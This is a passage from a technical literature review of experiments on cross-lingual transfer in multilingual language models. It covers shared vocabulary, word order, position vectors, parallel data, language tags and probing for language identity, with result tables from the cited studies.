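Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*. They trained masked-prediction models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese, and added a language prefix to every vocabulary entry, so that "Paris" in English and "Paris" in French became different tokens. Average XNLI accuracy was 1.2 points lower than in a comparable model that kept the tokens shared between languages.

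They also added anchor tokens by using a bilingual dictionary to replace up to 15% of the words in each training batch with translations. Chinese gained the most, rising from 68.3% to 72.1%, while French gained less than half a point. Anchor tokens help mainly when a language has few of its own, but these models could transfer without them.

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, removed joint training as well. Their method has four steps:

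1. Pretrain a BERT model on English alone.
2. Freeze all its layers and learn new token vectors for a second language, by masked prediction on text in that language.
3. Put the English token vectors back and fine-tune the layers on the English task, with the token vectors frozen.
4. Swap in the second language's token vectors and test.

Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning updates the layers on text in the second language. Even so, the basic version averaged 67.8% over the 15 XNLI languages. Giving each language its own position vectors and adding random noise during fine-tuning raised this to 70.0%, close to the 71.1% of bilingual models trained jointly. The gap was wider on question answering, where the basic version scored 61.1 and the joint models scored 67.0. Adding small trainable modules for the second language to each layer closed nearly all of that gap.

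The user of this system has to know the language to load the right token vectors, so the choice of vectors acts as a language tag. But the system's success shows that the layers of a purely English model can work for other languages when the token vectors are adapted to them.

The jointly trained bilingual models scored 71.1% with separate vocabularies and 70.4% with a shared one. But separate vocabularies also gave each language 32,000 tokens to itself, while the shared vocabulary had 32,000 for both, so the difference doesn't show that sharing tokens does harm. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens available to each language matters more than whether languages share them.

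### Scrambled and reversed sentences

If shared words contribute so little, word order may be what connects the languages. To test this, K and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of word pieces within each pretraining sentence, in both Fake-English and the target language. They left the fine-tuning data in its normal order.

With the heaviest scrambling, XNLI accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1%. On the name-finding task, Hindi fell from 62.9 to 2.9 out of 100, and even the lightest scrambling lowered it to 24.8. Spanish fell less, to 39.4 after the heaviest scrambling.

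These numbers probably overstate the role of word order in transfer. A model pretrained on scrambled text can't learn normal word order in any language, so some of the loss may be a general loss of ability. K and colleagues report no source-language scores for these models, which would help check this. Still, 43.1% is well above chance, so at least some of the transfer comes from something other than word order. Word frequency alone doesn't explain it, because accuracy fell nearly to chance when K and colleagues replaced the target text with random words drawn at their usual frequencies (last column of the table).

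Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, controlled for the model's general ability in the altered language. They paired each of four languages (English, French, Arabic and Hindi) with an altered copy of itself. For each pair, they compared zero-shot transfer with the same model's score after fine-tuning on labelled examples in the altered language. If the alteration only made the language harder, both scores would fall and the gap between them would stay small.

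Changing only the script left an average gap of 1 point on XNLI and less on part-of-speech tagging, which agrees with the Fake-English results. Reversing every sentence left larger average gaps, 10 points on XNLI and 30 on part-of-speech tagging, even though the reversed language used the same tokens as the original.

Changing the script and reversing the word order together hurt transfer more than their separate effects would suggest. For English on XNLI, the transfer gap was 2 points with a new script, 3 with reversed sentences and 19 with both. In part-of-speech tagging, transfer to reversed English was over 42 points worse when the script was also changed. It seems that a model can align two languages through either shared tokens or shared word order, but has little basis for doing so when both are missing.

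This explains how K and colleagues could find that shared words had almost no effect. None of their language pairs combined many shared words with a very different word order. Spanish shares many words with English but has a similar word order. Hindi usually puts the verb last, but it uses a different script from English, so there was little overlap to remove.

But reversal is an extreme change, since no natural language is the mirror image of another. Deshpande and colleagues also tried a realistic change by giving English the word order of French. When they added a new script to that, scores fell by a further 3 points on XNLI, 6 on finding names and 1 on parts of speech. French order is close to English order, so the drop for a more distant language could lie anywhere between these figures and the much larger ones for reversal.

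### Why reversal does so much harm

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) looked for the mechanism behind this multilinguality using a BERT small enough to train in under 40 minutes. They trained it on 17,000 sentences from a simplified English New Testament and a Fake-English copy. To measure alignment, they checked how often the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence in the other language was its exact counterpart, then averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1.

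The standard model scored 0.70, and reversing the Fake-English sentences lowered the score to 0.01. The reversed model predicted hidden tokens just as well, so the drop didn't come from a general loss of ability. This model is a small trained example of the network imagined in the previous section, which predicts every language well without connecting them.

Dufter and Schütze trace the effect to BERT's position vectors, which English and Fake-English share even though they have no words in common. In the standard setup, a word and its counterpart always occur in the same position. After reversal, the first word of a sentence corresponds to the last word of its copy, and that word's position depends on the length of the sentence, so the position vectors no longer consistently link words to their counterparts.

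A second experiment supports this account. Giving each language separate position vectors, while keeping normal word order, lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.30. Two other changes made little difference on their own. One gave each language its own versions of BERT's special tokens, such as the mask symbol. The other removed the training step that replaces some hidden words with random tokens, which can come from either language. All three changes together lowered the score to 0.12.

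To see whether this held for larger models, they trained a full-sized BERT on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia text, with a separate vocabulary for each language. Reversing the German text lowered German XNLI accuracy from 57% to 41% and did not affect Hindi. Making the three other changes instead lowered German accuracy from 57% to 37% and Hindi accuracy from 45% to 38%, while English accuracy stayed at 74%.

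These findings suggest that the Fake-English experiments did not remove all shared input. K and colleagues removed the shared words, but their models still had common position vectors and special tokens. Position is also a far stronger clue between a language and its exact copy than between English and Spanish, where a translated word often appears in a different position.

### When removing shared words destroys transfer

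All the models discussed so far learned by masked prediction. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on models that predict the next token and got a very different result.

Kallini and colleagues trained 24 models the size of the smallest GPT-2, pairing English with each of six other languages at four degrees of vocabulary overlap. The four versions for each pair all use XLM-R's tokenizer, so they split the text into the same tokens and differ only in which tokens have the same id in both languages. To separate a token, the researchers add a constant to its id in the second language. This avoids a common flaw of overlap experiments, in which changing the vocabulary also changes how words are split.

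They also split the shared tokens into two halves by how similar their meanings are in the two languages. For each token, they averaged XLM-R's hidden states over 100 occurrences in each language and compared the two averages. The half with the most similar averages contains names and cognates such as "actor" in English and Spanish. The other half contains false friends such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. The table gives XNLI accuracy after fine-tuning on English.

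| Target language | All overlapping tokens shared | Only tokens with similar meaning | Only tokens with different meaning | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

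Without shared tokens, transfer fell to chance or close to it. English accuracy stayed between 75% and 79% in every version, so the models hadn't become worse in general. The loss for Spanish was 32 points, compared with the 1.4 points that K and colleagues had found.

Even false friends were enough to restore transfer to Spanish and German completely. In Arabic and Chinese, shared tokens with similar meanings helped much more than false friends did, though they make up only about a tenth of the running text and many are English words that writers have mixed in. For the four languages less related to English, models that shared only false friends gave those tokens more similar hidden states in English and the other language than they gave words with the same meaning.

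The training objective might explain the conflict with the earlier studies, since the Othello models also predict the next token and also failed to align without anchor tokens. Word order can't explain it, because Spanish and English have similar word order and transfer to Spanish still collapsed.

Position encoding is another possible explanation. Kallini and colleagues used rotary position embeddings, which encode position inside the attention mechanism and add no position vector to the token. A model with this design and separate vocabularies lacks the clue that Dufter and Schütze identified. Its scores resemble those of Dufter and Schütze's full-sized BERT after the three changes.

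An experiment by Wu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They gave each language its own token vectors, position vectors and output layer, and drew random replacement words only from the same language. This removed nearly everything Dufter and Schütze removed, but XNLI accuracy fell by only 4.5 points on average. Training length could explain the difference, since Dufter and Schütze found that alignment appears late, when prediction has almost stopped improving. Kallini and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have helped their models. None of these studies trained both types of model on the same data, so the cause remains unknown.

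The 2025 result is more relevant to present-day language models, because most of them predict the next token and many use rotary embeddings. The older conclusion that shared words hardly matter holds for BERT-style models but may not hold for others. However, ordinary multilingual tokenizers always produce vocabularies with some overlap, and Kallini and colleagues found that any of the three kinds of overlap was significantly better than none.

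### Depth, size and shared layers

Transfer also requires the layers above the tokens to process both languages in a common way. K and colleagues varied the number of layers, making them narrower as they added more so that the number of parameters stayed roughly constant. With one layer, the model scored 66.6% in Fake-English and 45.0% in Russian, a gap of 21.6 points. With 24 layers, the gap was 11.3 points.

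Deeper models are also better in the source language, which could explain part of this improvement. But from 6 to 24 layers, Fake-English accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, from 78.3% to 78.9%, while Russian accuracy rose by 4.5 points, from 63.1% to 67.6%, so the extra depth helped mostly with transfer. The number of attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, had no clear effect.

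Wu and colleagues reduced layer sharing in eight-layer models by giving each language its own copy of the lowest layers. With separate copies of the lowest three, average XNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points. With separate copies of the lowest six, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 61.9% for French, from 68.7% to 43.6% for Russian and from 68.3% to 37.4% for Chinese. They conclude that shared parameters are the most important factor in transfer.

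That last drop may be exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues froze the language-specific layers during fine-tuning, so the model with six separate layers had only two others to learn the task. But French kept a fairly good score under the same restriction, which suggests that the much larger losses in Russian and Chinese come from the model failing to connect the languages.

Wu and colleagues suspect that networks use the same representation for two languages because this saves capacity. Dufter and Schütze tested a version of this idea by training a full-sized BERT, which had parameters to spare, on their tiny corpus. The alignment score was 0.58, down from 0.70 in the small model. When each language had its own position vectors, the score was 0.01, compared with 0.30 in the small model. A network with enough capacity to represent the languages separately seems to need more help from the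 input to build a shared representation.

K and colleagues found no such penalty for larger models. Their gap between Fake-English and Russian was 18.9 points with 4 million parameters, 13.3 with 133 million and 14.2 with 283 million. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Dufter and Schütze trained on 228,000 words, while K and colleagues had about a gigabyte of text per language, so even their largest model had less spare capacity. Artetxe and colleagues also showed that a common representation can form without pressure on capacity during joint training. They froze the English layers, so the new token vectors had to fit them.

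### Translations and similar content

A corpus can help a model connect two languages either by covering the same content in both, without linking individual sentences, or by presenting sentences side by side with their translations.

Similar content clearly helps small models. Dufter and Schütze's corpus contained every sentence in both languages. When they instead gave half of the text to English and the other half to Fake-English, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25, although these models also predicted text less well. Using about 100 million tokens per language, Deshpande and colleagues also found that transfer was best when the altered language contained the same sentences, worse with other Wikipedia text, and worst with general web text. The difference between Wikipedia and web text was 2 points on question answering and 17 on finding names. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the other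 language's Wikipedia with web text lowered scores by 1.4 points on XNLI and 6.2 on finding names. The test data for names came mostly from Wikipedia, which may have inflated the second figure.

Developers often add translated sentence pairs to pretraining data because they expect the pairs to make a model represent the languages more similarly. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested translations placed side by side at a far larger scale. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, about 80% English and 20% Finnish, with translated pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data.

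The four models ended up almost equally aligned. In every model, the main measure of alignment, a correlation between the hidden states of translated sentences, rose through the early layers to a peak of about 0.7 in the middle layers. When Leino and Tiedemann projected the hidden states onto the two main directions of variation, English and Finnish sentences overlapped in the middle layers of all four models, including the one without translated pairs.

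Leino and Tiedemann did find two small effects. The model trained without translation pairs had more neurons that responded mainly to one language. By a fairly loose criterion, 4,666 of its 132,096 neurons were specific to Finnish, compared with about 4,500 in each of the other models. But the number of language-specific neurons grew in all four models during training, so Leino and Tiedemann doubt that it is a good measure of alignment. The pairs may also have sped up alignment early in training. Leino and Tiedemann added a vector to the hidden states that made the models continue English stories in Finnish, then rated how well the continuations fitted. Relative to each model's normal Finnish output, the model with 5% pairs did best during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, and the model with none did worst.

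Their correlation measure ignores linear transformations, including the kind of rotation that would make a classifier trained on English fail when applied zero-shot to Finnish. The projections make such a rotation less likely in the middle layers, but the experiment did not test whether models trained on a task in one language could perform it in the other.

"No parallel data" also has a narrow meaning here. To keep the mix of text constant, Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of every model's corpus from the same translation collections, and the web text may contain unidentified translations. The result is therefore best read as showing the effect of adding sentence pairs to ordinary web data. It fits the decision to train XLM-R without the translation objective, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that similar content helps.

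### Connecting models after training

Wu and colleagues found in 2019 that even models with no shared layers are fairly easy to connect. They trained separate BERT models for several languages and fitted a rotation between the hidden states of each pair, using words matched across 10,000 translated sentences. For two tasks, finding names and parsing grammar, they trained new upper layers on the English model's hidden states. At test time they rotated the other model's hidden states to match the English ones and fed them to the new layers. These layers transferred reasonably well, though usually less well than a bilingual model.

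Zhou and colleagues, whose rotation raised the success rate of translation lookup from 0.2% to 88.7%, extended this in August 2026 to models that predict the next token. Their main models share a design, but each has its own vocabulary, parameters and training text. To rule out stray English text as the cause, they checked the other languages' training corpora and found at most 0.1%.

They measured how similar the hidden states were before any rotation, using a score that ignores differences in direction. Translated sentences averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. The score rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. It was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Across 36 language pairs, difference in syntax predicted the score better than any other factor they tested. Five larger models from different research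 groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71.

Mappings more flexible than a rotation came closer to the target vectors on average but found the right translation less often, about 81% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a rotation finds it more often because it preserves the angles between hidden states. The test with countries and capitals, which succeeded in 85% of cases for German, also worked for French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Success rates were at least 66%, compared with at least 76% when the copied state came from the same model.

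Joint training has to add a common set of directions, and shared tokens, position vectors and layers all push a multilingual model towards one. Kallini and colleagues' models without shared tokens might therefore contain two well-formed geometries oriented in different directions. If so, a fitted rotation should restore much of the transfer.

Separately trained models still need translations to link their languages, however. Zhou and colleagues fitted each rotation after pretraining, using about 4,000 sentence pairs translated by humans, whereas an untagged multilingual model has to learn the link between languages on its own.

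### From two languages to a hundred

Experiments with two languages can show that a feature of the training data isn't necessary for transfer. A single bilingual BERT that transfers without shared words proves that such transfer is possible, whatever happens in larger models. Evidence that a feature is necessary generalizes less easily to models with a hundred languages, because training on many languages can constrain or help a model in ways that training on two does not.

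One pressure on a multilingual model is that its languages compete for space. In a 15-language model trained by Artetxe and colleagues, average XNLI accuracy rose from 65.0% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to 70.5% with 200,000, which matched bilingual models that shared 32,000 tokens between two languages. Adding languages did little harm as long as each had enough vocabulary. K and colleagues trained one model on English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. Spanish and Russian scored within about 2 points of the bilingual models, but Hindi scored 50.7%, compared with 60.1% in the bilingual model. If they kept to their usual number of training steps, each language also received half as much training, which may explain part of the loss.

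Parameters also become scarcer. Dufter and Schütze had to use a tiny corpus to make a network large enough to represent two languages separately, and they doubt that anyone could do the same with 104 Wikipedias. If scarcity encourages shared representations, large multilingual models should align languages more readily than small bilingual ones, provided they have enough capacity to learn each language.

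The most important opportunity is indirect contact through a third language. Two Othello languages with no tokens in common still aligned well when each shared tokens with a third. Natural languages have many such connections. Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, but texts in both contain English names and abbreviations, so mBERT's transfer from Urdu to Hindi may depend partly on the English in its training data. Bilingual experiments exclude this effect because they have no third language. To measure it, researchers would have to give two languages separate tokens in a model trained on many others, then remove the languages that could connect them.

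## Pretraining experiments that add or remove language tags

Training a model with and without a language tag is a direct test of whether it needs one. Conneau and colleagues reported no such comparison for XLM-R, although they write that they departed from XLM only where a change improved performance. Other researchers have made the comparison with small bilingual models, translation systems, and a version of XLM-R that gets its tags in a different place. Their results depend mostly on whether the model has to write in a particular language.

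### A separator for each language

BERT reads two sentences at a time, each followed by a separator token that is normally the same in every language. K and colleagues pretrained their bilingual models again with a different separator for each language, which works as a language tag. They expected no effect on transfer, since BERT learns to distinguish languages without a marker. All the task training examples for this table were in Fake-English.

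| Model | Test language | XNLI, common separator | XNLI, own separator | Finding names, common separator | Finding names, own separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-English and Spanish | Fake-English | 78.5 | 78.4 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
| | Spanish | 70.9 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| Fake-English and Hindi | Fake-English | 79.3 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| | Hindi | 59.6 | 59.6 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Fake-English and Russian | Fake-English | 79.0 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
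| | Russian | 65.7 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 55.7 |

The changes are small, with both gains and losses. XNLI has 5,010 test pairs per language, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and even the Spanish gain of 1.3 points could be due to chance. In named-entity recognition, the Hindi score fell by 1.9 points and the Russian score rose by 1.5. Both changes exceed the spread over five runs, but those runs seem to have repeated only the training for this task, not the pretraining.

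This result is unsurprising because every token in these language pairs already identifies its language, so a tag adds no information. The tag also appeared only at the separator positions, so the other tokens could get its information only through attention.

The experiment shows that a tag doesn't have to hinder transfer. The model handled the Spanish separator at test time even though the task examples never included it.

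### A translation encoder that transfers better without its tag

Siddhant, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found a case where a tag did some harm. They fine-tuned the encoder of a translation system, the half of the network that reads the source sentence, on tasks such as XNLI. During translation training, each source sentence had followed a token naming the target language. All the training pairs had English on one side, so text in other languages always followed the token for English. Fine-tuning left the token out, so the encoder received text in a form it had never been trained on.

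To measure the effect, they trained two smaller systems to translate between English and four other languages. One had the token in front of the source sentence. The other encoded the token separately from the sentence, and the decoder, which writes the translation, could attend to both. The two systems translated about equally well, but the encoder without the token transferred better. It averaged 90.5 on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 89.6 for the encoder with the token, and 75.4 on XNLI, compared with 74.6. Most of the gain was in the target languages. For example, XNLI accuracy was 1.5 points higher in German and 0.4 points higher in English.

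Siddhant and colleagues blame the mismatch between the two phases of training. They could have tested this by keeping the token during fine-tuning, but they don't report doing so. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (Qu, Ding and Watanabe, 2024) suggests another reason. It compares a tagged encoder's hidden states for a translation into some language with its hidden states for a sentence already in that language, and finds that the two become more alike from layer to layer. So an encoder given a target tag already begins to turn the sentence into the target language. An encoder without the tag can't do this, so its hidden states may suit a cross-lingual classifier better.

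### Why translation needs a target tag

A translation system has to settle on a language before it can write anything. Let $s$ be the source sentence, $y$ the translation and $t$ the target language. The best prediction for a system without a tag is again an average:

$$p(y \mid s) = \sum_t p(t \mid s)\; p(y \mid s, t)$$

In the usual training data, English is on one side of every sentence pair, so an Italian sentence is always paired with an English translation, and $p(t \mid s)$ is 1 for English and 0 for everything else. An untagged system that has learned its data perfectly will translate Italian into English even when the user wants Dutch. This problem doesn't arise in XNLI, because its labels don't depend on the language.

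Qu and Watanabe (2022), in *Adapting to Non-Centered Languages for Zero-shot Multilingual Translation*, trained systems on English paired with Italian, Dutch and Romanian. They then tested zero-shot translation, meaning translation between pairs not seen in training, such as Italian to Dutch. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. One system scored 20.7 on the zero-shot pairs with a token naming the target language, and 0.6 when retrained without it. Its score on the trained pairs fell less, from 32.6 to 23.7, presumably because half of those pairs translate into English, and a non-English source always had an English target in training.

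Two other systems had decoder layers reserved for particular target languages, and removing the token lowered their zero-shot scores by only 0.2 and 1.7 points. But whoever runs these systems still has to choose the layer, which amounts to tagging the target language.

Removing the token only at test time should have a similar effect. Qu and colleagues state that the model then translates any source sentence into English, and they credit this observation to the 2022 paper. That paper's scores for removing the token at test time cover only the systems with reserved layers, which lost between 0.1 and 2.6 points. The default to English is therefore a reported observation without a supporting measurement, though the formula predicts it.

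English is the default only because of the training data. Qu and Watanabe also built a dataset without English in which Italian was always translated into Dutch, Dutch into German and German into Italian. A standard system trained on it with target tokens scored only 2.0 BLEU on the reverse directions, and a language detector classified 94% of its output as being in the wrong language. The source language had always predicted the target in training, so the system could fit the data without using the token. *Improving Zero-shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) describes the same drift towards whichever language was paired with the source, and reports gains of 2 to 3.8 points between Italian and Romanian with a target token.

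### How a source tag can do harm

Tagging the source language may worsen zero-shot translation if the source language is already too good a clue to the target language. *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of tagging the same transformer, using three datasets in which every training pair included English. Each cell gives the zero-shot BLEU score, followed by the share of output in the wrong language.

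| Tags | IWSLT17, 4 languages | Europarl, 4 languages | TED talks, 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target tag in the encoder | 16.0 (9%) | 32.3 (1%) | 10.7 (13%) |
| Target tag in the decoder | 10.4 (30%) | 30.7 (1%) | 3.1 (58%) |
| Source and target tags in the encoder | 2.0 (94%) | 8.0 (80%) | 4.1 (65%) |
| Source tag in the encoder, target tag in the decoder | 7.7 (49%) | 29.8 (2%) | 1.9 (77%) |

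Adding a source tag lowered the zero-shot score in every comparison, sometimes to nearly zero. The four methods scored within 0.3 points of each other on the language pairs used in training, so testing only those pairs would not reveal the drop.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a source tag, though redundant in theory, does harm by competing with the target tag. In a Russian-to-Italian example, the system with both tags in the encoder attended to them almost equally. Another possibility is that the source tag makes a bad shortcut easier to learn. In the training data, every non-English sentence is translated into English, and a source tag lets the model learn this rule from a single token. The experiment with Italian, Dutch and German fits this second explanation, but neither study tests it directly. The amount of data also matters. With about two million sentence pairs per direction in Europarl,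 the system with a source tag in the encoder and a target tag in the decoder scored only one point lower than the system with the target tag alone.

Putting the target tag in front of the source sentence works best for translation, but Siddhant and colleagues found it slightly harmful for classification. These results are compatible because the tag moves the encoder's representation of the sentence towards the target language, which helps a system that has to write in that language but does not help a classifier.

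### Modules that depend on a tag

X-MOD relies on language identity more than a model that receives a language tag in its input, because it cannot run until something selects a language module. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, designed it to stop languages from competing for parameters. Each language has about 7 million parameters of its own, and all languages share another 270 million. They also trained a model with the same architecture but a single module for all languages. When they increased the number of languages from 13 to 75, keeping the number of examples per language constant, the single-module model's performance fell while X-MOD's stayed steady.

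This is good evidence for giving each language its own parameters, but weak evidence about the effect of tags. Unlike the comparison model, X-MOD is given the input's language, but it also has more parameters overall, and no run separates the effects of these two differences.

The design also has a practical drawback. According to Hugging Face, a user can set a default language, which the model uses for any input without a language code. If the default is English, untagged German text runs through the English module. A sentence that mixes two languages has to go through one module or the other.

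Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues (2023), in *mmT5*, applied the same idea to a model that writes text, and their results show that a tag matters much more for this kind of model. After fine-tuning on summarisation, the ordinary multilingual model mT5 wrote its zero-shot summaries in the right language only 7% of the time. The other summaries often had the correct meaning but were in the language of the training examples. The modular version, mmT5, used the right language 99% of the time.

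On XNLI, the larger mmT5 scored 77.8%, compared with 75.1% for a model of equal size without separate modules. The gap was wider in question answering, at 76.3 to 68.7. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the gain was smallest on XNLI because the model has to produce only one token.

Selecting the right module wasn't enough to get the 99%. Fine-tuning changed the shared parameters until they no longer worked well with the frozen modules, and the model went back to writing in the wrong language. To prevent this, the researchers also had to freeze part of the decoder, mainly its feed-forward layers. A model can write in the wrong language even with a correct tag, as the system trained on Italian, Dutch and German also did.

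### Tags for pretraining only

Because masked prediction also calls for words in the right language, the last hidden state has to carry the language as well as the meaning, and a classifier that later uses this hidden state gets both. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *LANGSAMP*, tried to relieve the hidden state of this job by supplying the language just before the prediction. Their method works as follows:

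1. Take a passage whose language and script are known, and mask some of its tokens.
2. Run it through all the transformer's layers without a tag, which gives a hidden state $h_i$ at each position.
3. Add a learned vector for the language and another for the script: $o_i = h_i + E_{\text{language}} + E_{\text{script}}$.
4. Predict the masked tokens from $o_i$, and train the vectors together with the rest of the model.
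5. After pretraining, throw the vectors away and fine-tune on $h_i$ in the usual way.

Suppose that the output layer scores a candidate token $x$ by the inner product of $o_i$ with a vector $u_x$. The score then splits into two parts:

$$u_x \cdot o_i = u_x \cdot h_i + u_x \cdot (E_{\text{language}} + E_{\text{script}})$$

The second part is the same at every position in the passage and can act as a bonus for all Swahili tokens, say. The hidden state then only has to choose among Swahili words. (XLM-R's output layer contains another nonlinear step, so the split is only approximate.)

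Liu and colleagues continued training the smaller XLM-R on text in more than 500 languages and 30 scripts, once with the vectors and once without. They then fine-tuned on English and tested on the other languages, except in the retrieval tests, which need no fine-tuning.

| Test | Without vectors | With vectors | Gain, languages in XLM-R | Gain, languages new to XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding translations, Bible | 42.9 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
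| Finding translations, Tatoeba | 69.7 | 71.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Classifying Bible verses (Taxi1500) | 50.3 | 53.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Classifying topics (SIB200) | 75.0 | 75.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Finding names | 62.2 | 62.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 71.5 | 71.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The scores all rose, but several of the gains are too small to rely on. The largest, 3.1 points on Bible verses, is smaller than the 4.2-point standard deviation of the model without vectors across five fine-tuning runs. In an experiment with 5% of the data, language vectors alone raised scores on the two retrieval tests by 1.3 and 1.9 points and on the other four tests by at most half a point. With both kinds of vector, the score for finding names fell by 0.7 points.

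It is also unclear whether the method works for the reason its designers had in mind. They found that a sentence and its translation had more similar hidden states with the vectors than without (4.7% more similar for English and Arabic). But they subtracted each language's average hidden state before comparing, which removes any constant displacement between the languages, so the comparison can't show whether the hidden states carry less information about the language. Liu and colleagues themselves caution that the link between language-neutral hidden states and better transfer may not be causal.

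They chose not to test XLM's approach of adding language vectors before the first layer, because users would then have to supply a tag. So, like Conneau and colleagues, they did not compare XLM-R with and without these vectors.

### Metadata in next-token pretraining

All these experiments used encoders or translation systems, while most current language models predict the next token. The closest evidence for such models comes from experiments with other kinds of metadata. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars, with and without a description of the source before the text. Training with the descriptions improved results on tasks whose prompts were long enough to reveal the source, but worsened them when prompts were too short.

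The averaging formula suggests that this happens because a model that always has a tag in training can learn the prediction for each language, $p(x \mid w, \ell)$, without learning to estimate the language from the text, $p(\ell \mid w)$. If the tag is missing later, the prompt may have to be long to make up for it. If the result carries over from grammars to languages, a chatbot pretrained with language tags would do worst without them on one-line questions, where a tag would help most. LangSAMP largely avoids this risk because it adds its vectors after the last layer, so no transformer layer receives them as input.

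*Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests placing a summary in front of the document, which provides much more information than a language tag. In an English-only ablation, where identifying the language couldn't help, the average score over eight tests rose by 0.35 points, about as much as its margin of uncertainty, and the XNLI score rose by 2.3 points. A summary can therefore help for reasons other than identifying the language, so gains from this method in a multilingual model wouldn't show that the model had needed a tag. Neither study trained the same multilingual model with and without a plain language tag.

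### Redundant, harmful or necessary

For classifying passages of ordinary length, the evidence favours leaving the tag out, since adding one to the input either made no measured difference or slightly hurt performance. The case for a tag is stronger for very short texts and closely related languages, but none of these experiments tested those cases separately.

A tag does harm when a model learns to rely on it in training, but the tag is later missing or no longer predicts the output. The source tag in translation is the clearest example, and its effect was far larger than any measured in classification.

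When the input doesn't determine the output language, the model needs an instruction that specifies it. The training data must also pair the same source language with different target languages. Otherwise the model can get every training example right while ignoring the instruction.

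## Probing studies: reading language identity from hidden states

Models usually classify text just as well without a language tag. This could be because they infer the language from the text or because they can classify the text without identifying its language. Researchers train probes on a model's hidden states to find out whether it encodes the language.

### How a probe works

In a probing study, researchers run sentences in known languages through a pretrained model, save the hidden states at one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the language from them. The model's parameters stay fixed. Most language probes are linear. They have a vector $w_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$ for each language $\ell$, and predict the language with the highest score $w_\ell \cdot h + b_\ell$ for a hidden state $h$.

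The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences. With $N$ equally common languages, guessing gets $1/N$ of them right. A much higher score means the hidden states encode the language in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A program that identifies the language directly from the text is a stronger baseline than guessing.

A sentence has one hidden state per token at each layer, and the probe needs a single vector. Some researchers average the hidden states and others take a single position, such as the last token. With an average over $T$ tokens, the score becomes

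$$w_\ell \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_t + b_\ell \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} w_\ell \cdot h_t + b_\ell$$

At layer 0, the input to the first transformer layer, $h_t$ depends only on position $t$ and the token there. The probe in effect rates how strongly each token indicates each language and averages these ratings, much like a language identifier that counts words. A high probe score at layer 0 is therefore evidence about the tokens, not about any computation in the network.

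### Language identity in mBERT and XLM-R

Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested whether mBERT's hidden states retain less information about the language as they become more abstract. They took Wikipedia paragraphs in 99 languages, averaged the hidden states of the first two sentences, and trained a linear probe on several layers to identify the language. Accuracy was about 96% at every layer tested, including layer 0, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

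They found this surprising in a model that transfers so well between languages, and suggested that mBERT retains the information because predicting masked words requires it. A simpler explanation is that each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so information present at the bottom tends to persist unless a later layer cancels it. Accuracy would therefore stay roughly constant across layers if the network did nothing in particular with language identity.

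In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) used 110,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 73 languages. In the best layer, a linear probe on averaged hidden states identified the language of 96.0% of sentences for mBERT and 95.0% for XLM-R. The language identifier fastText, which works directly from the text, reached 91.8% when they retrained it on the same sentences.

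In Wu and Dredze's test, mBERT's layer 0 did as well as any other layer, so its four-point lead over fastText, a dedicated program, doesn't show that mBERT's layers identify the language. The lead may come from token vectors learned from far more text than fastText had.

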